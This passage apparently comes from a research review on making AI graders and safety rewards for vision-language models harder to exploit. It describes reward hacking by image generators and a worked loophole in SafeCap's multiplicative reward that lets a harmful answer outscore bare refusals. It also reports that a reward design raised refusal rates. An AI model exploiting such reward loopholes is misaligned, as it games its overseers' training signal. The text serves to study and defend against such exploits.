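Paired images test whether a model or a grader responds to the picture. *EviSafe* assigns a correct decision to each changed scene, so a model earns credit for changing its verdict only when the change matters. The edited pairs in SafeEditBench test judges in a similar way. A developer could test a grader by giving it the same explanation with the right image and with an unrelated one. If the scores are nearly equal, the grader should not be part of a reward for grounding. This test would need no human labelling, but it only detects graders that ignore the image altogether. Pairs that differ in one decisive object would be a harder test.

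Some methods try to make the grader or the reward less exploitable. Zou and colleagues have the grader correct both answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version. This reduced the preference for informative answers by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%. Li and colleagues train a second grader without images and give more weight to the examples it gets wrong, since those require looking at the image. Accuracy on other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. Both methods improved graders on fixed tests, but these results don't show how the graders would hold up while a model trains against them.

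*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a remedy during training, but on image generators rather than safety judges. Models rewarded for beauty or for matching the prompt learned to produce unrealistic pictures that scored well. Adding a reward that penalises unrealistic artefacts reduced the problem. This remedy requires knowing what the exploit looks like, so it is most useful after an independent check has found one.

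The shape of the reward matters as well. *SafeCap* scores an answer's usefulness $u$ and risk $h$ from 0 to 5 and combines them as

$$R = u \times 0.35^{h}.$$

A useful and safe answer can earn 5, while an equally useful answer with a risk score of 2 earns 0.61. Subtracting a multiple of the risk from the usefulness instead raised average safety by 5.1 points, but it also raised the assistant's refusal rate from 49.6% to 56.3% on MM-SafetyBench and from 21.7% to 29.6% on VLSBench. Some of the extra refusals may have been right, because both benchmarks consist of unsafe requests. General usefulness also fell, although the safety score alone would have favoured subtraction.

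The multiplied form also has a loophole. The grader is instructed to give a usefulness of 0 to a bare refusal, one that does not engage with the request, so the refusal's reward is 0. A harmful answer with the highest possible risk scores slightly more if it gets any credit for usefulness. If seven answers in a group are bare refusals and the eighth is harmful, the harmful one gets an advantage of +2.65 for this part of the reward, however small the difference. An explained refusal with even 1 point for usefulness would easily outscore the harmful answer, so the loophole matters only while the assistant's refusals are bare. Treating rewards below a small threshold as equal would close it.
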